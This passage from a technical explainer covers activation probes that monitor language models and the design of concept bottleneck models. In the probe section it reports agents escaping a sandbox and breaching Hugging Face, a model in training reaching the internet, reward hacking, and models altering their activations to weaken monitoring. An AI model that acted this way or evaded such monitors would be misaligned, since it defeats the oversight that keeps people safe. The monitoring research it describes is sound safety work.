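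A harmful request that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model, so the cascade misses it. Harmless requests that score above τ₂ raise false alarms because the language model doesn't check them. When harmful requests are very rare, it can make sense to drop τ₂ and have the language model confirm every alarm.

Suppose the service with a million requests does this and sets τ₁ low enough that the probe forwards 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The language model then reads about 20,000 requests. If it confirms 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones it reads, the service gets 90 true alarms and 200 false ones, compared with 9,999 false ones from the probe alone.

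That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the probe forwards the harmless requests that look most like attacks. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests but 14% of harmless security questions. At 14%, the cascade would raise about 2,800 false alarms.

The running cost per request is roughly

cost of the probe + share deferred × cost of the language model.

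Kramár and colleagues report that a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier, so nearly all of a cascade's cost depends on the share of requests the probe defers. When their selected probe deferred about 8% of requests to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. They also report a cascade that had a lower error than Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. The two figures probably describe different settings, because sending 8% of requests to Flash would cost about 1/12 as much as sending them all, if the deferred requests were of average length.

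The error bars are wide and overlap at most settings, so the results don't establish that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. The saving in cost is much more certain. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best settings from curves plotted on the test data, which favours the cascade slightly. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one parameter.

Deferring more cases to the language model lowered the error at first, then raised it. This can happen because the language model misclassifies some cases that the probe would have classified correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive second stage, gave a higher error than Flash at every level of cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

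Setting the two thresholds separately also lets the deferred band be wider on one side of the probe's usual threshold than the other. The simplest kind of cascade doesn't allow this, because it defers every case within a fixed distance of that threshold. If false alarms are ten times as harmful as missed attacks, the best band may extend much further on one side.

### What it costs to run a probe

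The monitored model computes its activations anyway, but software still has to copy them out. Gao measured this step on Qwen2.5-7B. Copying one layer's activations added no measurable delay to a single request, which took about 26 milliseconds to process. For batches of eight requests, it added 0.067% to the processing time. The copied activations took up 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on the text's length.

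These figures exclude the probe itself, though a linear probe adds little. They also exclude reviewing alarms and dealing with users whose legitimate requests the system has blocked, which is likely to be the largest expense for many operators. Gao did not measure either, so the results can't show whether the monitors would be worth running.

### Probes in deployed systems

Google's deployed probes for detecting cyberattacks draw on tests that Kramár and colleagues ran on users' prompts. The researchers did not test whether a monitor could stop a harmful reply partway through, and they name output monitoring as an important next step.

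In the 2025 work that introduced the moving-average probe, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also tested cascades. According to Kramár and colleagues, the cascades achieved most of the performance of a language-model classifier without using much more compute than the probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a successor from January 2026, uses activations from every layer of the model instead of just one. According to Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

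OpenAI uses probes to watch its own models for misbehaviour. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a layered system in which probes check a model's activations for patterns, and other models then examine its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to involve a person. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as its internal use of the coding tool Codex.

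OpenAI tested the system on a recording of an incident in which its agents escaped a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Detecting a known incident in a replay is easier than detecting a new one, because the developers already know what to look for.

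A live case from September 2026 is better evidence. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how many false alarms the system raises or how much the probes contributed, since the other layers could have caught the behaviour too.

A probe can also read a model other than the one that serves users. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, helped the Japanese internet company Rakuten build probes that detect personal data. The probes use sparse-autoencoder features from a "sidecar", a separate model that runs alongside the main one. Goodfire reports 96% performance for probes on the sidecar, against 51% when the same model acted as a judge. It also reports that the probes cost 10 to 500 times less than common language-model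 judges, with comparable accuracy.

Goodfire also reports that sparse-autoencoder probes outperformed other methods on text in languages other than English and when some labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues tested many datasets and found no such advantage with wrong labels, so Goodfire's result may be specific to this task. All of Goodfire's figures are self-reported and concern its own product.

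*Reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training by cheating, is a newer target for probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) claims that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that probes can detect it in real time.

According to Booth, Goodfire later used probe signals in training to penalise a model for opening an answer file that researchers had told it not to open. The company had tested this only on models about 1/300 the size of frontier systems. A developer who trains a model this way should keep separate probes for monitoring, because the model could learn to cheat without setting off the training probe.

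### Keeping a probe working after model updates

A company may update a deployed model many times without retraining its probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* measures how such updates affect linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests and personal data, and distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The study covers 2,520 combinations across different layers, training samples and updates.

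The two main kinds of update are *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and *LoRA* fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights to change the model's behaviour. *QLoRA* combines the two by fine-tuning a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 AUROC | Fell below 0.70 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit or 4-bit | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
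| Quantization, other weight-only methods | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization did little harm, but fine-tuning often did a lot. Merging the LoRA weights into the model gave almost the same results as keeping them separate, so the damage comes from the new weights, not from how the operator runs the model.

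Some probes degraded much more often than others. Probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57.1% of combinations, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones. The last group stayed stable even though some of the updates retrained how the model refuses requests. A probe can keep working after an update that changes the behaviour it is meant to track, and it can fail after an update with a different purpose.

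AUROC also understates how much updates harm the probes. Across all updates, the median AUROC loss for the high-stakes probes was only 0.014, but their median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 points. An operator who keeps the old threshold may do even worse. For example, if an update lowers every score by 0.5, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but cases that used to score just above the threshold no longer raise an alarm. If an update raises every score, false alarms increase.

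The information usually survives the update. In the study, new probes fitted to the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mainly moved the direction along which the property was readable. A less demanding repair realigns the updated model's activations with the original ones and needs no labelled examples. In a targeted test, it fixed all 111 degraded combinations. Features of a probe and its activations also helped predict which monitors would fail, so an operator with many probes can check the most vulnerable ones first.

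This evidence comes from small models and fairly light fine-tuning, which leaves the architecture unchanged. A new generation of a model may have activations of a different size, in which case the old probe won't work on them. The operator then has to run the labelled examples through the new model, fit a new probe and set a new threshold on fresh harmless cases. This is much easier if the operator has kept the labelled texts as well as the saved activations.

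Putting the probe on a sidecar, a second model that reads the text, avoids part of the problem because updating the main model doesn't change the sidecar's activations. But the operator has to pay to run the second model, and the probe can't access anything that only the main model computes. Activations can also change without an update. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that some models can alter their own activations enough to weaken monitoring.

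## Building a concept bottleneck model

The developer of a concept bottleneck model has to choose the concepts before training. This choice limits how accurate the model can be, and the source of the concept labels affects whether each value represents the concept it is named after.

### Two parts and one assumption

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer as y = f(g(x)), where the concept encoder g outputs k concept values for an input x and f is the label predictor. The encoder is usually a deep network, as hard to interpret as any other, but the label predictor is much simpler. In the more than 100 papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, it is most often a single layer of weighted sums, so a concept's contribution to the answer is its value times its weight. In the sparrow example from the first section, "striped chest" contributed 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 to the score for *song sparrow*.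 The split also makes errors easier to trace. If a bird's attributes are right but its species is wrong, the error is in the label predictor.

A more complex label predictor is somewhat less readable. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network to compute X-ray grades from the concepts. A radiologist can see the concept values that network received, but can't read each concept's contribution from the weights.

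In symbols, the assumption that the input adds nothing once the concepts c are known is

p(y | x, c) = p(y | c).

The concepts need to contain enough information to predict the label. If two bird species differ only in beak length and the concept list covers only chests and crowns, the label predictor can't distinguish them, even with a perfect encoder. The concepts don't have to *cause* the label, however. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could accompany severe arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade.

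### Independent, sequential and joint training

Each training example consists of an input x, its true concept values c and its label y. Write L_C for the error on one concept and L_Y for the error on the label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- *Independent:* train g to predict the concepts by minimising ∑ ∑ⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ). Separately, train f on the true concept values by minimising ∑ L_Y(f(c), y).
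- *Sequential:* train g in the same way and freeze it. Then train f on the encoder's estimates by minimising ∑ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- *Joint:* train both parts together by minimising ∑ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ ∑ⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)].

The outer sums run over the training examples, and j runs over the concepts.

Independent training fits the label predictor to the true concept values, but in use the predictor receives the encoder's estimates. Suppose the encoder gives "striped chest" a value of about 0.4 for striped birds and 0.1 for plain ones. A label predictor trained on true values of 1 and 0 might put its boundary at 0.5 and treat every bird as plain. Sequential training would move the boundary to about 0.25. Independent training works better when a person supplies the true values by hand, because the predictor was trained on true values.

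Sequential training can also use images that have a label but no concept annotations, because f needs only the encoder's estimates.

Joint training favours accuracy on the final answer, because errors in the answer can now change the encoder too. The strength of this effect depends on λ, the weight on the concept loss. With a very large λ, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and nothing makes its "concept" values match their names. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for X-rays and 0.01 for birds. When they tried 0.01 on the X-rays, the concept values matched the true concepts less well. For birds, 0.01 is less extreme than it looks, because the loss is summed over 112 attributes, which gives them a combined weight of about 1.1.

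No training scheme dominates the papers in the survey. Knab and colleagues warn that joint and sequential training can both lead to leakage.

### Accuracy on birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues' bird dataset has 11,788 photographs. The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. The encoder therefore learns to predict an attribute even when it isn't visible in the photograph. The knee X-ray dataset has 36,369 examples with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In this dataset, two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

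The table gives the errors on new data. Arthritis grades run from 0 to 3, and the X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the predicted and true grades. The standard network has the same structure as the bottleneck models but is trained without the concept labels. The "multitask" network outputs the concepts alongside its answer but doesn't compute the answer from them.

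| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and two of the three versions slightly outperformed the standard network. On birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two versions' were more than 6 points higher. The multitask network is arguably the fairer comparison, because it was also trained on the concept labels. The joint model's error rate on birds was 3.7 points higher than the multitask network's.

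The joint bird model's 19.9% error also depends on giving its label predictor raw concept scores, which can be any number, instead of probabilities between 0 and 1. When Koh and colleagues switched to probabilities, which are easier to read and to correct by hand, the error rose to 22.4%. They suspect that restricting the scores to that range makes training harder.

Concept labels can partly replace training examples. On the X-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it. On the birds, the joint model was only slightly more accurate than the standard network when data was scarce.

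Koh and colleagues offer a simplified theory of when a bottleneck helps. They assume that the concepts are noisy weighted sums of the input's d entries and that the label is a noisy weighted sum of the k concepts. Excess error is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. With plenty of data, an independent bottleneck's excess error, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

[(k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

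where σ_C² is the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² the noise in the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input entries, a label noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the bound is 0.11/1.1, or one tenth. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, it rises to about one half. A bottleneck should therefore help most when a few cleanly measured concepts summarise a large input and the label itself is noisy. Real encoders aren't linear, so this is a guide to the tendency and not a prediction for X-rays.

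A bottleneck can also make a model less dependent on irrelevant features of the image. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using a different type of background for each species. In the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of these images, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48.2–49.6%. In training, the background perfectly predicted the species, but it was a poor predictor of a concept such as black wings, which many species share and which therefore appeared against many backgrounds. The test favors bottlenecks because the researchers tied the background to the species and not to the concepts. If most striped birds had appeared on grass, the encoder could have learned to detect grass instead of stripes.

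### Where the concepts come from

Knab and colleagues distinguish choosing a model's concepts from teaching the model to connect each concept to patterns in the data, two tasks that earlier papers often treated as one. In Koh and colleagues' work, people chose the concepts and supplied the labels the model needed to learn them. Labelling every bird photograph with all 112 attributes takes about 1.3 million judgements. Koh and colleagues point out that the extra work may be acceptable in medicine, because a doctor who is already examining an X-ray can note a few more details.

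Most applications have no such labels, so developers increasingly turn to other models. A language model can propose the list. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use prompts such as "List the most important features for recognizing something as a 'goldfish'." A vision-language model then scores each image for each proposed concept. The usual choice is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text and gives an image and a matching description similar vectors. The score for concept j is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

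cⱼ = cos(image vector, text vector for concept j).

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares the main designs that work this way. *Language in a Bottle* (LaBo, 2023) gives the CLIP scores directly to a label predictor, so the operator has to run CLIP on every new image. *Label-free concept bottleneck models* (2023) use the scores as training targets for a separate concept encoder, which doesn't need CLIP once trained. A later design, VLG-CBM, replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, a model that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. This gives a yes-or-no label for each concept, and the boxes help filter out doubtful detections.

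*Post-hoc* concept bottleneck models, also from 2023, start from a network that somebody has already trained. The developer freezes the network, computes concept values from its activations and trains a new label predictor on those values. If the network is CLIP, its text vectors can supply the concept directions. With labelled examples of each concept, the developer can instead fit a linear probe per concept. For an activation h and probe directions v₁ to vₖ, the concept layer is then

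(v₁·h, v₂·h, …, vₖ·h).

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model uses ordinary linear probes, but its answer depends on their scores. Building one takes few resources, but like the probes, it depends on what the original training made readable.

Another approach finds the concepts before naming them. *Discover-then-Name* trains a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations, then uses CLIP to find a word for each resulting feature. This avoids the need to write a list of concepts, but it also means that nobody can specify which concepts to include. Knab and colleagues note that such methods can produce hundreds or thousands of features for a person to inspect.

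Concept lists written by language models also need checking. Debole and colleagues checked the published bird concepts for three designs, which the developers had already filtered, and found "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice". A photograph of a bird can't show any of these, but the label predictor can still give such a concept a large weight, because CLIP returns a score for any phrase.

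More than 80% of the papers in Knab and colleagues' survey deal only with images, and recent papers increasingly use CLIP and language models to choose concepts and detect them. The quality of these machine-made labels therefore matters for much of the field.

### Whether machine-made concepts match their names

Debole and colleagues tested this on images for which expert concept labels exist. They gave every design the experts' list of concepts, so only the labelling differed. The datasets were computer-generated scenes with coloured shapes, photographs of celebrities' faces, and the bird photographs. Precision and recall here refer to labels that mark a concept as present, and treat the experts' labels as correct.

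On birds, the best labeller was Grounding DINO, with a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. On faces, the best was LLaVA, a small chat model that accepts images, with a precision of 69% and a recall of 67%. On the coloured shapes, no labeller did well on both precision and recall. CLIP had the highest precision, at 32%, with a recall of 30%. The names of colours and shapes should be easy for any of these models, so Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial scenes are too unlike the photographs the labellers learned from.

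Some of the better figures may overstate how well the models perform. LLaVA's prompt included the class of each image before the question about a concept. If the bird labels are the same for every bird of a species, as in Koh and colleagues' version, a model that knows the species could answer from general knowledge without using the image. Getting yes-or-no labels from CLIP also required labelled examples, because the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each concept.

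A follow-up paper, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), measured the finished models and added a dataset of skin lesions, where the concepts are seven types of lesion and the task is to tell malignant from benign. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for the final answer, then the average AUROC of the concept values against the expert labels. F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model. The "hybrid" is the researchers' own method.

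| Source of concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all training images | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.91 | 0.69 / 0.97 |
| Experts, 340 images | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.84 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.27 / 0.66 |
| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
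| Hybrid on CLIP, 340 images | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.92 |

The label-free bird model identified species almost as well as the model trained on all the expert labels (0.67 against 0.69), but its concept values ranked the birds slightly worse than guessing. A user who saw a high value for "striped breast" would have learned nothing about the breast. The label predictor can still identify the species as long as the values differ between species, whatever the concepts are called. In the 2025 experiments, this model also used an image network that had already learned to tell these species apart. Debole and colleagues attribute LaBo's poor result on birds to the lack of such a network.

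In the face task, which was to predict a celebrity's gender, all three machine-labelled models were more accurate than the fully expert-trained one but had much worse concepts. Good accuracy on the task is therefore no evidence that the concepts are sound, and a developer has to check them against at least some expert labels. The revised journal version of the 2025 study (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) keeps this conclusion.

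VLG-CBM's bird concepts scored an AUROC of 0.91, which is evidence that machine labels can work when the labeller suits the images. The same design scored 0.50 on skin lesions. The labellers in these experiments are small by current standards, and Debole and colleagues left larger ones to future work because running them on every training image takes much more computation.

The hybrid method asks experts to annotate a few images and spreads their labels to the rest. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a concept's value for a new image from annotated images with similar vectors. The similarity of two images with vectors z and z′ is

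α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where α and ρ are fitted to the data. Annotated images close to the new one therefore count for more, and the model reports high uncertainty when none are close. The method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts the experts should label next.

With 340 annotated images, between 0.7% and 7% of the training data, the hybrid predicted concepts more accurately than the purely machine-labelled models on all four datasets, though only narrowly on birds. Its probabilities were also far better calibrated, meaning that when it gave a concept a probability of 80%, the concept was present about 80% of the time. Much of the benefit may come simply from combining a good pretrained model with some real labels. Linear probes trained on the same kind of vectors, with the same number of annotated images, matched the hybrid in two of eight comparisons. For a developer with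 a few hundred expert labels, a post-hoc bottleneck made of probes is a sensible baseline.

Li and Huai filter machine labels without using any expert ones. Their method keeps a concept for an image only if Grounding DINO's confidence is at least 1 − λ, with a single λ for the whole dataset. They define three losses, which are high when the kept concepts fit other classes too well, cover too little of the class's candidate list or repeat one another. For each loss, they choose the smallest λ for which the average over N calibration images is at most

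α − (1 − α)/N,

where α is the loss they are willing to accept. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 images, that limit is 0.0991. Using the largest of the three values of λ guarantees that each expected loss on new images stays within its own budget, provided they resemble the calibration images. The losses themselves come from a vision-language model's similarity scores, however. The guarantee doesn't limit how many labels are false, and on images that such models misread, a label could pass the filter and still be wrong.

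### When the list is incomplete

A developer rarely knows in advance which concepts a task requires. Several methods let information that the chosen concepts leave out reach the model's prediction, but each makes the model harder to interpret.

The simplest remedy is a longer list of concepts. The expert list for the birds has 112 concepts, while the original label-free model used 370, VLG-CBM used 723 and LaBo used at least 2,000. These models were more accurate in their developers' own tests than in Debole and colleagues' experiments with 112 concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that a long list lets more information through even when many of its concepts are meaningless, and they cite earlier work in which randomly generated concepts had the same effect. A weighted sum of 2,000 values is also a poor explanation. Developers therefore often penalize the size of the label predictor's weights,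 which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so that each answer depends on a few concepts.

*Concept embedding models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, keep the list short but give each concept a vector instead of a single number. For every concept, the encoder computes one vector for its presence, c⁺, one for its absence, c⁻, and a probability p that it is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

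p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

If the vector for a concept's presence is c⁺ = (2, 1), the vector for its absence is c⁻ = (0, −1) and the predicted probability that it is present is p = 0.9, the mixture is 0.9c⁺ + 0.1c⁻ = (1.8, 0.8). The separate vector for absence addresses a problem that Knab and colleagues describe in ordinary bottlenecks, where zero can mean that a concept is absent, that the evidence is weak or that its presence is unknown.

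Both vectors depend on the photograph, so two birds with equally striped chests can have different "striped chest" vectors, and the difference can give the label predictor other information about the bird. This information makes up for missing concepts but makes the model harder to interpret. A user can still read p, but the predicted label depends on all the entries of the mixture, which have no names. With 16 numbers per concept, the bird model would have 1,792 unreadable values in place of its 112 readable ones.

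A *side channel* leaves the named concepts as single numbers and adds a separate path from the input to the answer. Suppose a side channel in the sparrow model adds 1.5 to *song sparrow* for one photograph. The scores are then 2.7 + 1.5 = 4.2 for song sparrow and 0.6 for house sparrow. If a birdwatcher sets "striped chest" to 0, song sparrow still wins by 1.5 to 0.6, whereas without the side channel the answer would change to house sparrow. The side channel may be adding 1.5 because it detected the stripes itself. Koh and colleagues identified this drawback in 2020 and suggested penalising the side channel or training it not to carry information about the named concepts.

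Side channels can make the named concepts more trustworthy, because the model no longer has to encode unnamed information in them. Knab and colleagues describe a 2025 design that uses one for this purpose. With a side channel, the concept values may be accurate but explain only part of the answer. The drop in accuracy when the side channel is switched off gives a rough estimate of the size of the unexplained part.

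*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary text as the bottleneck instead of a fixed list of concepts. A multimodal language model writes several captions for each image, usually five, following a prompt that asks for details such as colour, shape and texture. Software replaces any class names with a neutral phrase such as "the object", because a caption that named the class would make the task trivial. A text classifier then predicts the label from each caption and averages the results. The classifier receives only the captions, so a person can read all of its input.

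The classifier is itself a transformer, without a readable weight for each concept. Cagliyan and colleagues estimate which phrases mattered by erasing them one at a time and measuring how far the score for the correct class falls. They then group similar phrases into a list of concepts for each class. The captions can also be wrong, and the censoring removes only the names the developers thought to list.

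## Correcting a prediction through its concepts

In an *intervention* on a concept bottleneck model, a person replaces a predicted concept value and reruns the label predictor to get a new answer, without retraining the model. Koh and colleagues expected interventions to be most useful where people can judge the concepts more easily than the answer. For example, someone who can't name a sparrow's species may still see that its chest is striped.

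### How a correction changes the answer

Suppose a bird model has three concepts, and its label predictor gives one species the score

3 × stripe + 1 × yellow − 2 × hooked bill − 2.5.

For one photograph, the concept encoder predicts 0.2 for "stripe", 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.1 for "hooked bill". The score is 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 2.5 = −1.2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.23. A birdwatcher sees that the bird is striped and sets "stripe" to 1. The score becomes 3 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 2.5 = 1.2, and the probability rises to 0.77.

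With a linear label predictor, every edit changes the score by

weight × (new value − old value).

The edit to "stripe" adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Setting "yellow" to 1 instead would add only 0.1 and raise the probability to 0.25. A correction therefore makes a large difference only if the old value was far off and the concept has a large weight.

Correcting a concept is harder when the label predictor takes raw concept scores, because "present" has no fixed value on that scale. Koh and colleagues set a concept in their sequential and joint bird models to the 95th percentile of its training scores to mark it present, and to the 5th to mark it absent. They suspect that this makeshift rule is partly why corrections helped these models less than the independent model. Corrections helped more in a joint model that used probabilities instead of raw scores.

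### Corrections by a simulated expert

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by having software replace the predicted concept values with the true ones. For the knee X-rays, they ranked the ten concepts by how much correcting each one alone improved the predicted grades on validation data, then corrected them in that order. Correcting the first two lowered the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

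Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after several corrections. Each correction covered a group of related attributes, such as all the possible wing colours, since a person who can see the wing can judge them all at once. Koh and colleagues corrected the groups in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified.

The independent X-ray model did slightly worse than the others before any correction and best after all ten concepts were corrected. This is expected, because its label predictor was trained on true concept values. In a joint model with too little weight on the concept loss, inserting the true values slightly increased the error, because the model's concept values no longer matched their names well.

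The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird of a species has the same attributes. Because the attributes are shared, correcting enough of them nearly identifies the species. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that correcting every concept cut the error on birds to zero but left about 29% of answers wrong on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs.

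An incomplete list of concepts can limit how much corrections reduce the error. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the concepts a task required in artificial data, the error remained around 13% after all the available corrections. It fell to zero when no concepts were hidden.

### Which concept to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, so the order of corrections matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next concept, including these three:

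- *Uncertainty:* choose the value p closest to 0.5, using the score 1/|p − 0.5|.
- *Contribution:* choose the concept that contributes most to the current answer, found by multiplying its value by the output's sensitivity to it.
- *Expected change:* choose the concept whose true value is expected to change the answer most.

The score for the third rule is

(1 − p) D(y₀ ‖ y) + p D(y₁ ‖ y),

where y is the current set of answer probabilities, and y₀ and y₁ are the probabilities after setting the concept to 0 or 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

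The table applies the rules to the bird above, assuming it is striped and yellow and has no hooked bill. The last column gives the probability of the species after correcting that concept alone.

| Concept | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Contribution | Expected change | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.149 | 0.77 |
| Yellow | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.25 |
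| Hooked bill | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.27 |

Uncertainty and expected change both pick "stripe", the correction that helps most. The contribution rule picks "yellow", which is already nearly right.

On the real bird photographs, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 in order of uncertainty. When each correction covered a whole group of attributes, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. On SkinCon, ordering by expected change did best, though its advantage over random order was smaller. Computing expected change requires 2k + 2 runs of the label predictor for k concepts, or 226 runs for a bird model with 112 concepts. This computation is usually negligible compared with the expert's time.

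No practical rule for ordering the corrections was best in every setting, and one that aims to reduce the uncertainty of the final answer did worse than random order under some training schemes. Shin and colleagues also found that a fixed number of corrections improved predictions more when they shared it across a batch of images, giving difficult images more corrections than easy ones.

### Mistaken corrections

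The person making corrections may be unable to see the relevant part of the image. A common practice, which Koh and colleagues describe in their appendix, is to set the concepts for hidden body parts to zero. Shin and colleagues tested this on bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Setting the hidden concepts to zero raised the error to more than seven times its original level. A black tern whose wings are out of view still has black wings, and recording them as "not black" makes the species harder to identify. A correction interface therefore needs a "can't tell" option that leaves the predicted value unchanged.

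An accurate correction can make a prediction worse if the training labels leave out exceptions. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts and some have white ones, but the majority vote labels all of their underparts black. For the terns with white underparts, Shin and colleagues found that a correction reduced the error only if it entered black, so a birdwatcher who correctly entered white could make the prediction wrong.

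People also misjudge concepts and may not notice when the model's predictions need correcting. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) therefore train the model to defer some predictions to a person. Each concept predictor and the label predictor have an extra output that means "defer". A wrong prediction by the model carries a penalty of 1. Deferring carries a penalty of λ, plus another 1 if the person is wrong. If the model gets a concept wrong in 15% of similar cases and the person in 10%, deferring lowers the expected penalty only when λ is below 0.05.

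The outcome can depend entirely on λ. On artificial data, the system passed every final answer to the simulated person when λ was below 0.05. The experiments used simulated or previously recorded human labels, and for some judgements they assumed the person was always right, so they don't show how well the method works with someone who is tired or influenced by the model's suggestion.

### Whether people make better decisions

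In two small studies, people made the edits themselves. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. The seven participants who edited concepts averaged 78.6% accuracy, and the other five averaged 78.0%. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's answer.

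In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Those who saw its concepts played significantly better than those who saw only its suggested move, but editing the concepts brought no significant further gain. Players agreed with the model 86.7% of the time in games with edits and 77.1% of the time in games without. Part of this difference arises because a move counted as agreement if it matched the model's answer either before or after an edit. Furby and colleagues warn that some of the added trust was misplaced.

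These samples were too small to detect a modest benefit, and neither study had a group that worked without the model. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger studies, each with an unaided group. The participants were non-experts recruited online. In the first study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them.

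Participants received no support, the model's label alone, the label with its six concepts, or the label with six concepts they could edit. The concepts appeared as boxes, blue for "detected" and grey for "not detected". When the concepts were editable, clicking a box reversed it and updated the label. The table gives participants' accuracy.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
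| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. But when the model was wrong, fixed concepts helped, raising participants' accuracy from 55% with the label alone to 68%. Editing made no clear difference, as participants were right on 82% of the emails where they edited something and 83% of the others.

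On birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than unaided participants, while the label-only group did not. The group with editable concepts scored 83% and the label-only group 79%, but this difference was not significant. It became significant (p = 0.049) only when Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 of 86 participants who had never edited anything, which raised the editable-concept group's score to 86%.

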